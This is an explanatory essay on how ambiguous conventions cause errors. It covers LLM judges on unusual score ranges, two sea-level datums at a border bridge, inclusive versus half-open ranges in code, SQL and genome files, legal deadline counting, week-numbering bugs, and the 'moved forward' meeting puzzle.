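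Kim and colleagues conclude that the problem arises when the scores a judge tends to give don't line up with the ends of the range. An unusual starting value alone doesn't explain it. On a scale from 6 to 7, the judge gave the top score to 77.9% of answers. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, its most common score was the maximum, 2.04, and its other common score was 2.00, which converts to about 95 out of 100. A tendency to give whole numbers would explain the 7.0 but not all the results, because on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 the most common score was 4.6.

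A neutral zero made little difference in this experiment. Average scores on a scale from −5 to 5 were within about two points of those on the 0 to 5 scale. But most of the answers were good enough for top marks, so the judge rarely had reason to choose a score near the middle.

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they listed the permitted scores (6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2) and told the judge to choose from the list. In the other, they told it to use the highest score for a fully correct answer, the lowest for a completely incorrect one and the scores between for partly correct answers. The table shows how many scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale still differed, after conversion, by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0 to 5 scale.

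| Task | Original prompt | List of scores | Meaning of the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| Expert science questions (GPQA Main) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Varied, difficult requests (Arena-Hard) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

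Explaining the ends of the scale worked better on every task than listing the scores. It almost solved the problem for mathematics, where a judge can tell whether an answer is fully correct. It helped much less with the varied requests in Arena-Hard, where "perfect" is a matter of judgement. GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score to only 24.2% of the answers there. An ordinary scale such as 0 to 5 would avoid most of the problem without extra instructions.

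Stronger models' scores usually changed less when the range was unusual. Kim and colleagues compared 17 judges on a 0 to 5 scale and on one from 0.74 to 1.48. Only 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model. The range also matters less for ranking. When eight models wrote the answers, their order stayed the same on all six scales the researchers tried, although the scores fell by almost 10 points on some of them.

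### Two sea levels at Laufenburg

Countries measure heights above sea level from different reference levels. Germany uses the North Sea, while Switzerland and Austria use the Mediterranean. The average level of the sea varies from coast to coast, so a mountain on a border can have two official heights. The Zugspitze is 2,962.08 metres high in the German system and 2,962.33 metres in the Austrian one, according to *The projects "D-A-CH Geoid" and "European Alps Geoid"* by Germany's federal mapping agency, BKG.

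The difference caused trouble at Laufenburg, a town divided between Germany and Switzerland by the Rhine. During a routine check in December 2003, the managers of a new bridge found that the German and Swiss parts were 54 centimetres apart in height. Workers had already poured two sections of concrete. According to Schweizer Gemeinde's *Laufenburg, eine geteilte Stadt, die zusammengehört* (2016), the two sea levels differed by 27 centimetres, and someone had presumably written a minus sign for a plus, so the correction went in the wrong direction.

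The Local's *The bridges of a meddlesome canton* (2010) gives a simpler explanation, that the Germans didn't know the Swiss measured heights from a different sea. But if nobody had corrected for the difference, the gap should have been 27 centimetres. The actual gap was exactly twice that, which fits the sign error much better.

The direction of the gap is also consistent with a sign error. Near Laufenburg, the same point has a greater height in the Swiss system than in the German one. (BKG puts the difference at 31 centimetres in the neighbouring town of Bad Säckingen, and it varies along the border.) Suppose a point on the planned road was at 300.27 metres in the Swiss system. Its German height should have been 27 centimetres less, or 300.00 metres. Someone who added 27 centimetres instead would get 300.54 metres, and the German side would end up 54 centimetres too high. If the mistake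 happened while converting a German height into a Swiss one, the Swiss side would end up 54 centimetres too low. The German side would be higher in both cases, and The Local reports that the builders had to lower that side.

If this account is right, the engineers knew about both conventions and still got the bridge wrong. They discovered the mistake because the two halves had to meet. The bridge opened in December 2004, and its road still rises slightly towards the middle.

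### When was "pre-industrial"?

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries agreed to keep global temperatures well below 2°C above "pre-industrial levels" and to try to limit the rise to 1.5°C. The agreement gives no dates for "pre-industrial", so readers can't tell from the text alone which temperature counts as zero warming.

Climate scientists now usually measure warming from the average temperature for 1850–1900. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and the World Meteorological Organization both use this period because it is the earliest with thermometer readings from enough of the world. It is not really pre-industrial, since people had been burning coal in steam engines for more than a century. In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated that the world warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900, although the likely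 range, from −0.1°C to 0.3°C, includes no warming.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a year falls above or below the 1.5°C limit. The World Meteorological Organization put 2023 at 1.45°C above the 1850–1900 average. Measured from 1750, it would be about 1.55°C. The baseline does not affect how much warmer 2023 was than any other year. A single year above 1.5°C would not mean that the world had breached the limit, because the IPCC judges long-term warming by 20-year averages.

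## Does a range include its ends?

Each end of a range is either inclusive, meaning it belongs to the range, or exclusive, meaning it doesn't. When the manager asks for reports scored "between 3 and 6", the assistant has to decide whether to include the 3s and the 6s, because "between" can be used either way. It usually includes the ends in "a number between 1 and 10", but not in "a village between Leeds and York".

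Whether a range includes its ends matters most when the range contains few values. With whole-number scores, the band from 3 to 6 has only four possible scores, so leaving out 3 and 6 could remove half the reports. If the assistant scores to two decimal places, the band has 301 possible scores, and few reports will land exactly on 3 or 6.

### Four ways to write the numbers from 2 to 12

Programmers must choose whether a range includes its ends whenever they process part of a list. In *Why numbering should start at zero*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1982) compared four ways to specify the whole numbers 2 through 12.

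| Form | Condition | Lower end | Upper end | Difference between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 ≤ i < 13 | inclusive | exclusive | 11 |
| b | 1 < i ≤ 12 | exclusive | inclusive | 11 |
| c | 2 ≤ i ≤ 12 | inclusive | inclusive | 10 |
| d | 1 < i < 13 | exclusive | exclusive | 12 |

There are 11 numbers from 2 to 12, so subtracting one bound from the other gives the right count only in forms a and b. These two forms also make ranges easy to join, because neighbouring ranges share a bound. In form a, for example, the range after 2 ≤ i < 13 begins 13 ≤ i. Dijkstra accepted both advantages but pointed out that they give no reason to choose one form over the other.

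To choose between them, Dijkstra looked at ranges that start from the smallest natural number, which he took to be 0. In form b, the numbers from 0 to 5 become −1 < i ≤ 5, and −1 is not a natural number. He called this ugly and concluded that the lower end should be inclusive.

An inclusive upper end is awkward when a range is empty. If both ends are inclusive, 0 ≤ i ≤ 0 still contains one number, so an empty range starting at 0 has to be written 0 ≤ i ≤ −1. With an exclusive upper end, it is 0 ≤ i < 0. Only form a, 2 ≤ i < 13, avoids both problems. It is a half-open range, which includes its lower end and excludes its upper end, and is written [2, 13) in mathematics.

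The argument does not depend on starting from 0. Dijkstra (1990), in *Another Filler of the YoP Institute*, noted that the classical Greeks' smallest number was 2, because they didn't regard 1 as a number. They would have found 1 < i just as unnatural.

The −1 can also cause serious bugs. Programs often store the length of a list in a type of variable that cannot hold negative values. In the language C, subtracting 1 from a zero of this type gives the largest value it can hold, often 4,294,967,295. A program written to process items 0 to n − 1 inclusive may then try to process more than four billion items in an empty list.

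Dijkstra also cited experience with Mesa, a programming language developed at the research centre Xerox PARC, which had a notation for each of the four forms. He reported that forms b, c and d had been "a constant source of clumsiness and mistakes" and that Mesa programmers were strongly advised to avoid them. He offered this evidence "for what it is worth" and gave no error counts. It is also hard to interpret, because having four notations in one language could cause mistakes even if all four were equally good.

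Dijkstra argued that programmers who use half-open ranges should also number items from 0. The range for N items is then 0 ≤ i < N instead of the clumsier 1 ≤ i < N + 1, and each item's number is the count of items before it. He numbered his manuscript pages this way, by counting the finished pages on the floor.

Dijkstra wrote the 1982 note after a mathematician at his university accused younger computer scientists of pedantry for numbering from 0. The note marks the end of each remark with "End of Remark", another habit that some people found provocative. Dijkstra defended it by mentioning a student who almost failed an exam after assuming that the questions ended at the bottom of the first page.

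### The case for inclusive ends

In everyday speech, people usually count both ends of a range. A shop that opens Monday to Friday is open on Friday, and pages 10 to 20 include page 20. A guide to the numbering used in the UCSC Genome Browser, a website for exploring genomes, describes inclusive counting as more intuitive and compares it to counting the fingers on one hand from one to five. But a hotel booking from 3 to 6 May covers the nights of the 3rd, 4th and 5th and not the 6th, so that range is half-open.

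A more technical objection is that an exclusive upper end has to name a value after the last one, and there may not be one. ktbarrett's *Indexing Base-ics* gives the example of INT_MAX, the largest number an ordinary integer variable can hold in C. Lists of named values have the same problem. A half-open range from Monday to the end of the week would need an eighth day to mark its end. On the manager's scale, the band from 8 to 10 would become "8 up to but not including 11", although the scale has no 11.

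This objection is sound, but ktbarrett also says Dijkstra rejected inclusive upper ends because the difference between the bounds would no longer equal the length. Dijkstra actually rejected them because of how they represent an empty range. Another critic, Artir, in *Why Numbering Should Start At One*, admitted to misreading the argument after a reader worked through it for a system that starts at 1. In that system, an empty range with inclusive ends is 1 ≤ i ≤ 0, which uses a number the system doesn't have.

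Both forms can therefore fail at an extreme. Inclusive ranges need a value below the smallest when they are empty, and half-open ranges need a value above the largest when they reach the top. Programs probably handle empty lists far more often than they reach INT_MAX, which favours half-open ranges in code. A manager choosing reports rarely needs an empty range, so inclusive ends are better there.

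nelhage, in *Indices point between elements*, suggests numbering the gaps between items, much like the marks on a ruler. In a list of the letters A, B, C and D, gap 0 comes before A and gap 4 after D. The range from gap 1 to gap 3 contains B and C. No letter sits on a bound, so there is no end to include or exclude.

Most requests refer to items rather than gaps, so programming languages still have to choose a convention. Ruby has both. The range 1..3 includes the 3 and 1...3 excludes it, so a reader who overlooks one dot will get the range wrong.

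### Ten sections and eleven posts

Numbering gaps also helps with a well-known puzzle. How many posts does a straight 30-foot fence need if it has one every 3 feet? It needs 11, because there is a post at each end. Many people answer 10 because they divide 30 by 3, which gives the number of sections between the posts.

Programmers call this a fencepost error. Someone who subtracts 2 from 12 and concludes that there are ten numbers from 2 to 12 makes the same mistake. For whole numbers with both ends included, the count is

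last − first + 1

The puzzle also has an unstated convention that the fence stands alone. A 30-foot fence between two buildings might need only nine posts, because the walls support its ends. A fence in a closed loop needs ten, because the last section returns to the first post.

People make the same error when counting time. The Time Pyramid, a public artwork in Germany, will consist of 120 concrete blocks, with one added every ten years. It should take 1,190 years to build, because 120 blocks have only 119 intervals between them.

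### How a query loses 31 January

The "+ 1" in the formula works only for values that come in whole steps. If all scores are whole numbers, 3 ≤ s ≤ 6 and 3 ≤ s < 7 select the same reports. If the assistant also uses half points, a report with a score of 6.5 falls in the second range but not the first. Dates and times differ in the same way, because dates count whole days while a time can fall anywhere within a day.

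Suppose a shop wants a list of its January sales. Its database records the exact time of each sale, and someone asks for all sales with a time

BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-01-31'

In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, BETWEEN includes both ends of a range. But when the database compares a date with an exact time, it treats the date as midnight at the start of that day. A query for sales BETWEEN 1 January and 31 January therefore finds a sale made at exactly 00:00 on 31 January and misses every later sale that day. If sales are spread evenly over the month, the total will be about 3% too low, which a reader could easily mistake for a slight drop in sales.

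The PostgreSQL wiki's *Don't Do This*, a list of common mistakes in using the database, also warns of double counting. If one report covers 1 to 8 June and the next covers 8 to 15 June, a record from exactly midnight on the 8th appears in both. Such records may be common, because software often uses midnight when it converts a plain date into an exact time.

Ending the query at 23:59:59 on the 31st, an obvious repair, can still miss records from the last second of the day. In *Fractions of seconds in timestamps*, a post to a PostgreSQL mailing list, rihad (2012) asked whether such a query might miss a record from 23:59:59.1234. Chris Angelico replied that it probably would. PostgreSQL records times to the millionth of a second, so there are 999,999 possible values between 23:59:59 and midnight.

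The wiki and Angelico both recommend a half-open range. For January, the condition is

time >= '2026-01-01' AND time < '2026-02-01'

Nobody has to work out the last possible moment of the month or how many days February has. The next month's query starts where this one stops, with no gap or overlap.

BETWEEN would have worked if the database had stored only the date of each sale. The PostgreSQL wiki describes it as safe for dates and whole numbers, but a bad habit. A query like this could give correct totals for years, then start missing sales from the last day of each month once the database also records the time of each sale.

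### When 100 bases become 99

Biologists describe part of a genome by its position on a chromosome, a long string of chemical units called bases. GFF, a common file format for this, numbers the bases from 1 and includes both ends of a range. Another format, BED, numbers them from 0 and includes the start but not the end. The first 100 bases of a chromosome are therefore "1 100" in GFF and "0 100" in BED.

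| Numbers in the file | Read as GFF | Read as BED |
|---|---|---|
| 1 100 | bases 1 to 100 (100 bases) | bases 2 to 100 (99 bases) |
| 0 100 | invalid, as there is no base 0 | bases 1 to 100 (100 bases) |
| 11008 11008 | base 11008 | nothing |
| 11007 11008 | bases 11007 and 11008 | base 11008 |

(The table describes every base by its ordinary position, counting from 1.)

A correct conversion from GFF to BED subtracts 1 from the start and leaves the end alone. The end stays the same because counting from 0 lowers the number of the last base by one, and BED's exclusive end is one higher than that number.

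Losing one base in 100 matters because many genetic variants change just one base. As the third row shows, such a variant disappears if someone copies its GFF coordinates into a BED file. A researcher who starts one base late can also misread a gene, because cells read its bases in groups of three when they make a protein. ATG GCA becomes TGG CA, and every group after that is wrong too.

The UCSC Genome Browser uses both conventions. Its web pages show inclusive ranges counted from 1, while its database stores half-open ranges counted from 0, which makes lengths easier to calculate. The software identifies the convention from the punctuation a user types. "chr1:11008-11008" is an inclusive range covering one base on chromosome 1, and "chr1 11007 11008", with spaces, is the same base in BED form.

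File names are a less reliable guide. UCSC's online tool for converting positions between genome versions returns results in the same convention as the user's input. If a user enters inclusive positions, the results are also inclusive, but the file name still ends in ".bed".

UCSC's documentation also misled a careful reader called Genya. It said that a BED range from 0 to 100 covers "the bases numbered 0-99". Genya took this to mean that a variant at position 11008 should be "11008 11009" in BED form, and reported the database's "11007 11008" as a counterexample to UCSC's conversion rule. Brian Lee of UCSC replied that the rule was correct. The drawing software numbers the bases from 0 to 99, while users see them numbered from 1 to 100. Lee agreed that the documentation's explanation was confusing.

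Oxbow's *Coordinate conventions*, part of the documentation for a tool that reads genome files, describes mixing conventions as one of the most common sources of off-by-one bugs in genome software. This judgement is based on experience rather than a measured error rate.

### Rome's extra leap days

Julius Caesar's reformed Roman calendar, which began in 45 BC, required an extra day every fourth year. His priests had let the old calendar drift far from the seasons, and they soon misapplied the new rule too.

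The Roman writer Macrobius described the mistake more than four centuries later. *Caesar's reform of the calendar* (Pearse, 2014) quotes a translation of his account. The priests added the leap day at the beginning of each fourth year instead of at the end. After 36 years they had added 12 leap days instead of nine. To remove the three extra days, the emperor Augustus ordered 12 years without a leap day.

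Macrobius doesn't explain why the priests counted as they did, but the usual explanation is that Romans included both ends. According to Tondering, the Romans called one date in each month the Nones because it was the ninth day before another, the Ides. In most months these fell on the 5th and the 13th, which are eight days apart by modern counting. The Romans got nine by counting the Ides as the first day and the day before it as the second.

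If the priests counted years in the same way, a leap year was both the fourth year of one group and the first year of the next:

- Year 1, 2, 3, **4**
- Year **4**, 5, 6, **7**
- Year **7**, 8, 9, **10**

Leap years then come every three years, which gives 12 in 36 years. Macrobius's own description explains this spacing only if the priests double counted in a similar way. Adding the day at the start of the fourth year would have made the first leap day earlier, but the later ones would still have been four years apart if the priests had started each new count with the following year.

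The same passage uses both ways of counting. Macrobius first reports that Caesar wanted a leap day "every fourth year". After describing the correction, he writes that the day was to come at the beginning of "every fifth year", as Caesar had ordered. The two phrases can only describe the same interval if the second counts both leap years. Augustus had the arrangement engraved on a bronze tablet so that people would follow it. (Historians still disagree about exactly which years were leap years before the correction.)

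### How the law counts days

A person who has 14 days to reply to a court document needs to know whether the day it arrives counts as the first. *How to Calculate Time for Filing Documents*, from the US District Court for the District of Arizona, explains that Rule 6(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure leaves out the day of the event that starts the period and counts every day after it, including weekends and holidays. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday, the deadline moves to the next day that is none of these.

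If the event happens on Wednesday 3 June, the deadline is therefore Wednesday 17 June. The period contains the days that satisfy

3 < day ≤ 17

This is form b in Dijkstra's table. The difference between its bounds is the length of the period (17 − 3 = 14), so anyone can find the deadline by adding 14 days to the date of the event. His objection to form b hardly matters here, because every calendar day has a day before it.

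Someone who mistakenly counted 3 June would arrive at Tuesday 16 June. But the mistake doesn't always change the deadline. If the event happens on Monday 1 June, the mistaken count ends on Sunday 14 June, so the deadline moves to Monday 15 June, which is also the correct date.

Before December 2009, the federal rules did not count weekends and holidays in short periods. A notice from the US Courts about the change quotes a judge's complaint that "ten days always lasts at least fourteen days". A ten-day period could therefore end on the same day as a 14-day period that began with it, or even later.

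European law also leaves out the day of the event when counting a period. The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the start of a period at the first hour of its first day and the end at the last hour of its last. An act that applies from 1 March and expires on 31 March is therefore in force from the start of 1 March to the end of 31 March.

Periods of weeks, months or years are harder to define. Under the regulation, a one-month period ends on the same date in the next month as "the day which initiates the period", a phrase that corrects the wording first printed. Suppose an event happens on 3 March. The day of the event doesn't count, so the first day of the period is 4 March. If 3 March initiates the period, it ends on 3 April and lasts exactly a month. If 4 March does, it ends on 4 April and lasts a month and a day.

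Lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, records a dispute over such a day in a case under the rules for European officials. The appeal period was three months. The applicant sued on 21 May 1985, supposedly one day late, and relied on the regulation to argue that the appeal was in time.

### A deadline at midnight

Leaving out the day of the event makes sense when the event happens partway through the day. In *Matthew and others v Sedman and others*, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the same rule applies when the event happens at midnight. Lord Stephens (2021) gave the court's unanimous judgment.

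The case concerned a family trust that owned shares in Cattles, a company that had published misleading information. The trust could claim money through a scheme set up for a Cattles subsidiary, Welcome Financial Services. The deadline for claiming was the end of Thursday 2 June 2011, and the trustees, who were professional accountants, missed it. Their successors and the trust's beneficiaries sued them on Monday 5 June 2017.

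English law allowed six years to sue "from the date on which the cause of action accrued", meaning the date the right to sue arose. The result depended on whether those six years included Friday 3 June 2011.

| | 3 June 2011 counts | 3 June 2011 doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Six years end on | Friday 2 June 2017 | Saturday 3 June 2017 |
| Last day to sue | Friday 2 June 2017 | Monday 5 June 2017, when the court office reopened |
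| Claim of 5 June 2017 | too late | in time |

The claimants relied on more than 200 years of cases in which judges had left the first day out of the count. In one, Robert Mercer signed a deed at 8 pm on 22 February 1791 and died late in the evening of 22 April. The deed could stand only if he lived for 60 days after signing it. The House of Lords did not count the day of signing, so he had lived for only 59 days.

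Stephens accepted the general rule but found that its purpose was to stop part of a day from counting as a whole one. An older case had illustrated this with a hypothetical one-day time limit. If the event that starts the limit happens a few minutes before midnight and that day counts, the person has only those few minutes to act. None of the cases the claimants relied on involved an event at midnight.

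Here, the claimants could have sued at any time on 3 June 2011. If that day didn't count, a one-day limit would have given them two full days, and the six-year limit would have given them six years and a day. Stephens therefore counted it, and the claim was too late. A judge had reached the same result in 1913, in a case about a debt due by the end of 22 September 1906.

The lower courts had disagreed about when the right to sue arose. The first judge placed it at the first moment of 3 June, while the Court of Appeal placed it at midnight itself, not on 3 June. Stephens leaned towards the second view but saw no need to decide. On either view, six years measured continuously from that midnight end at the midnight between 2 and 3 June 2017. Midnight is like one of nelhage's gaps, since it separates two days without taking up any part of either.

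The wording of the statute could not settle the case either. Lord Mansfield had concluded in 1777 that "from" can "mean either inclusive or exclusive", and Stephens thought it would be wrong to rely on the word alone.

The judgment applies only to England and Wales. If a period would begin partway through a day, Scottish legislation moves its start to the beginning of the next day. Northern Irish law excludes the day from which a period runs, so a court there might have to decide whether a right that arises at midnight belongs to the day before or the day after. A claim like this one could depend on the answer.

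## When does a week start, and which day is meant?

The manager's request for "last week's incident reports" also depends on which day the week starts on. ISO 8601, the international standard for writing dates and times, starts the week on Monday. Calendars in the United States usually start it on Sunday.

Software needs to know which day starts the week locally to draw a calendar. All major systems, including every mobile phone, take this from Unicode CLDR, a database of regional conventions. According to a copy posted online, the database's list from October 2019 used Monday as the worldwide default. The exceptions were fifteen countries that started on Saturday, including Egypt and Iran, the Maldives, which started on Friday, and a group that started on Sunday, including the United States, Canada and Brazil.

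The list keeps changing. China moved from Sunday to Monday in 2022, and Unicode CLDR's *CLDR 46 Release Note* includes a new first day for the United Arab Emirates. Iceland moved from Monday to Sunday, according to the *CLDR 48 Release Note* (2025). A new entry may just correct an old one, so this doesn't mean that Icelanders changed their habits in 2025.

Every week on the list starts on a Friday, Saturday, Sunday or Monday, so Monday to Thursday always fall in the same week. Christoph Päper points this out in Unicode CLDR's *Need to split firstDay into firstDay for calendar display*, a discussion among people who work on the database. "The week of Tuesday 1 December" is therefore fairly safe, although people may still disagree about which weekend belongs to it.

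### "Last week" on a Sunday

Suppose the manager asks for last week's reports on Sunday 6 December 2026, or three days later.

| Rule for "last week" | Asked on Sunday 6 December | Asked on Wednesday 9 December |
|---|---|---|
| Latest full week, starting on Monday | 23 to 29 November | 30 November to 6 December |
| Latest full week, starting on Sunday | 29 November to 5 December | 29 November to 5 December |
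| Latest full week, starting on Saturday | 28 November to 4 December | 28 November to 4 December |
| Seven days ending yesterday | 29 November to 5 December | 2 to 8 December |

On Sunday 6 December, "last week" under the Monday rule and "last week" under the Sunday rule share only one day, 29 November. Under the Monday rule, 6 December is the last day of the current week, so last week ran from 23 to 29 November. Under the Sunday rule, 6 December is the first day of a new week, so last week ran from 29 November to 5 December. On any other day of the week, the two versions of "last week" share six days.

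If the office is closed on Sundays and has no Sunday reports, both rules select the same reports on any day from Monday to Saturday. A manager and an assistant could work together for years without finding out that they follow different rules. The first time the manager asks for reports on a Sunday, the two rules will select none in common.

The seven-day rule matches the Sunday rule on 6 December, so the manager couldn't tell from that day's reports which of the two the assistant was using. By Wednesday they share only four days. (Even someone who starts the week on Monday might say "last week" on a Sunday and mean the working week that has just finished.)

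### Different rules in AI research

AI researchers also have to choose a rule when they teach models to work out dates. In *Memory-T1*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about long conversations. They used GPT-4 to date the events in each conversation, and their prompt defined "last week" as the seven days ending the day before the person spoke.

*A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses calendar units instead. Its system turns a phrase such as "last year" into a short program that calculates the dates. The instructions define "last year" as running from 1 January to 1 January, not as "a rolling 365-day window". They apply the same principle to weeks but have no entry for "last week".

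Du and colleagues don't follow their own rule consistently. In their example, someone mentions "the meeting last week" on Friday 20 June 2025, and they date the meeting to between 9 and 13 June, the Monday and Friday of the previous working week. The rule in their prompt gives 13 to 19 June, which overlaps with the example only on 13 June. The calendar rule gives 9 to 15 June.

The choice can affect training because part of the reward in Memory-T1 depends on whether an event falls within the period covered by a question. An event gets 1 point if it falls entirely within the period, 0.5 if it partly overlaps and −1 if there is no overlap. If the question covers 9 to 13 June, the meeting scores 1 with the dates in the example and 0.5 with the dates from the prompt. This is only one part of the reward, and Du and colleagues don't report how many of their conversations contain "last week".

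The instructions by Su and colleagues have similar problems. In one example, "this week" starts on a Monday. In another, the week after Friday 12 April 2024 starts on Tuesday 16 April, which fits none of the conventions in the CLDR list. The printed result may be out of date, or the software may have a bug. Su and colleagues discarded any program that failed to run, but a program can start the week on a Tuesday and still run.

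They also contradict themselves about months. Under their rule, "last February", written on 1 March 1998, means February 1998, which had ended the day before, but their example gives February 1997. Both readings are reasonable, so a person could easily make the same mistake.

### How a day in 2025 belongs to 2026

Many businesses number the weeks of the year, so they need a rule for numbering the week that contains New Year's Day. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, ISO 8601 requires week 1 to have at least four days in the new year. ISO weeks end on Sunday, so week 1 is the week that contains the year's first Thursday.

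Monday 29 December 2025 therefore belongs to week 1 of 2026. That week ran until Sunday 4 January, and its last four days were in 2026. The year a week belongs to under this rule is called the ISO week-year, and it can differ from the calendar year on up to three days around New Year.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also requires week 1 to have at least four days in the new year, but its epidemiological weeks start on Sunday. The week from 28 December 2025 to 3 January 2026 had only three days in 2026, so epidemiological week 1 started on 4 January, the last day of ISO week 1. Every epidemiological week that year started six days after the ISO week with the same number. For example, ISO week 20 ran from 11 to 17 May, and epidemiological week 20 ran from 17 to 23 May.

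In 2025 the two systems were only one day apart, and they will be again in 2027. An analyst who compared them in 2025 might have decided the difference was too small to matter. In 2026, the same analyst would have compared American cases with European cases from almost a week earlier.

Unicode CLDR has used one setting for both the first column of a calendar and the numbering of weeks. In February 2025 its maintainers rejected a request to split the setting. They have since announced that default week numbers will follow the ISO rule from version 49. Each row of a calendar that starts on Sunday will then contain days from two numbered weeks, because the Sunday belongs to the previous ISO week.

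### Twitter's trip to 2015

Programmers can easily print the ISO week-year by mistake. In Java, for example, "yyyy" stands for the calendar year and "YYYY" for the week-year. The two match for almost the whole year, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the error.

This probably caused a failure at Twitter on Sunday 28 December 2014. According to *Twitter back online after limited blackout* (2014), the trouble lasted from 4:00 pm to 9:25 pm California time. Some users couldn't sign in, and TweetDeck, an application for reading Twitter, showed tweets as a year old. The company blamed "a bug in our front end code" and gave no further explanation.

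*Twitter time warp*, a thread on a programming forum, attributes the bug to the week-year, but only as "word on the street". The date Twitter's servers sent is much better evidence. Slashdot's *Twitter bug locks out many users* quotes it as "Mon, 29 Dec 2015", but 29 December 2015 was a Tuesday. The day of the week was right for 2014 and only the year was wrong, which is what the week-year would produce. An application that relied on this date would calculate that a tweet from a minute ago was a year old.

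The time of the failure fits too. The trouble started at 4:00 pm in California, which was midnight in Greenwich, and web servers give dates in Greenwich Mean Time. By that clock, Monday 29 December, the first day of ISO year 2015, was just beginning.

One Slashdot commenter thought the same code would have worked in the previous three years. It would have worked on 29 December in each of those years, but ISO year 2014 began on 30 December 2013, so the code should have failed that day. If the week-year was the cause, Twitter presumably introduced the mistake during 2014.

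A program with this bug will make the opposite error on Friday 1 January 2027. That day belongs to week 53 of 2026, so the program will date it 1 January 2026.

### A meeting "moved forward" two days

People who agree on the calendar can still disagree about which way a date has moved. Psychologists have often tested this by telling people, "Next Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days," and asking what day the meeting is now on. *Moving Forward in Space and Time* (Bender, Rothe-Wulf and colleagues, 2012) reports that roughly half of American respondents say Monday and the other half say Friday.

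The usual explanation is that English speakers picture time in two ways. In "we are approaching the deadline", people move towards the future, so forward means later and the answer is Friday. In "the deadline is approaching", events move towards people, so forward means earlier and the answer is Monday.

If a writer and a reader each understand "forward" as later with probability p, independently of each other, the chance that they disagree is

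2p(1 − p)

If people are evenly split between two answers, a random pair will disagree 50% of the time. A moderate preference for one answer doesn't reduce this much. If 71% of people say Friday, a random pair will still disagree 41% of the time.

That 71% comes from *The Effects of Day of the Week on Temporal Ambiguity Resolution* (Medimorec, 2021), a study of 208 people in the United States. Of those who answered on a Friday, 71% said Friday, compared with 53% of those who answered on a Monday. Medimorec suggests that people may have had the current day in mind, or may have been in a better mood on Fridays. The study can't separate these explanations.

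Travel seems to matter as well. Medimorec describes an earlier experiment in which people on a plane were more likely to say Friday than people waiting for one. Passengers in flight are moving forward, which fits the idea that people use their experience of space to think about time.

But the connection with space is weaker than this suggests. Bender and colleagues compared how people in four countries used "front" for objects and "forward" for future events. In the United States, 77% placed an object's front on the side nearer to them, but only 50% moved an event nearer to the present. In China the figures were 56% and 96%. Only the German participants were consistent, as about 90% chose the nearer side for objects and the earlier date for events.

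Personality and mood may also shift the answer. In their review of this research, *To each their own*, Feist and Duffy (2023) report that happier, angrier and more extroverted people were more likely to say Friday, while anxious or depressed people were more likely to say Monday. But the difference between introverts and extroverts disappeared when the question was about a party. The researchers had expected it to grow, because extroverts look forward to parties more.

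A Chinese experiment on mood has a more basic problem. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Event Valence and Emotional States on the Metaphorical Comprehension*, asked students in Beijing to imagine a pleasant trip, an argument with a shop or a late essay, then told them that the event had moved by two days. In the trip group, 83.3% chose Friday, and pleasant events generally led to more Friday answers than unpleasant ones. But the Chinese verb meant only "move", and the question added that the new date might be earlier or later, so the students had to guess. Someone who expects holidays to be postponed would also say Friday. The analysis left out students who didn't report the intended emotion, which removed almost half of the argument group.

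Differences between languages are much larger. Feist and Duffy collected these results for translations of the question:

| Language and wording | Answered Monday |
|---|---|
| Swedish | less than 20% |
| Standard German | up to 95% |
| Swiss German, "nach vorne verschobe" | 89% |
| Swiss German, "nach füre verschobe" | 59% |
| Dutch in the Netherlands, "naar voren verplaatst" | 74% |
| Dutch in Belgium, "voorwaarts verplaatst" | about half |
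| Mandarin, "qian yidong" (forward move) | 87% |
| Mandarin, "yidong" (move) | 41% |

The two Swiss German phrases both translate as "moved forward", but one is far more ambiguous than the other. Some differences between languages may therefore come from the translator's choice of words rather than from how speakers think about time.

Lai and Boroditsky (2013), in *The Immediate and Chronic Influence of Spatio-Temporal Metaphors on the Mental Representations*, partly avoided this problem by giving the same English question to two groups in the United States. Of the native English speakers, 68.2% said Friday, compared with 38.2% of the Mandarin-English bilinguals. None of the Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, who answered in Mandarin, said Friday. A fluent reader of English can thus apply a convention from another language without any sign of it in the message.

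Lai and Boroditsky also asked other participants what time a clock would show if they moved it forward an hour from 1 pm. All 28 native English speakers said 2 pm. They may have agreed on what "forward" meant here because English speakers have a settled way to talk about changing clocks.

The even split over the meeting question doesn't tell us how often people will disagree about other things. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that found some consistency between people's answers to that question and to questions about book pages, an alarm clock and the Winter Olympics, so people may well have a general tendency to read "forward" one way. But the clock result suggests that a familiar phrase can override that tendency.

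The meeting question also has a second ambiguity. On a Monday, "next Wednesday" can mean the Wednesday two days away or the one nine days away. The answers don't show which one people have in mind because they only name a weekday, so two people can both say Friday and mean Fridays a week apart.

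## Why does neither side notice?

If two people expect the same meeting on different Fridays, they will discover the misunderstanding when only one of them shows up. A manager who receives incident reports for the wrong week may never get such a clear sign.

Psychologists have found that people overestimate how many others share their meanings and how often listeners understand them. These findings help explain why people see no need to check, although the main experiments did not cover conventions about which end of a scale is good, when a week starts or whether a range includes its ends. Even people who check can miss a difference, because two readings of a request may give the same result in almost every case.

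### People overestimate how many others agree

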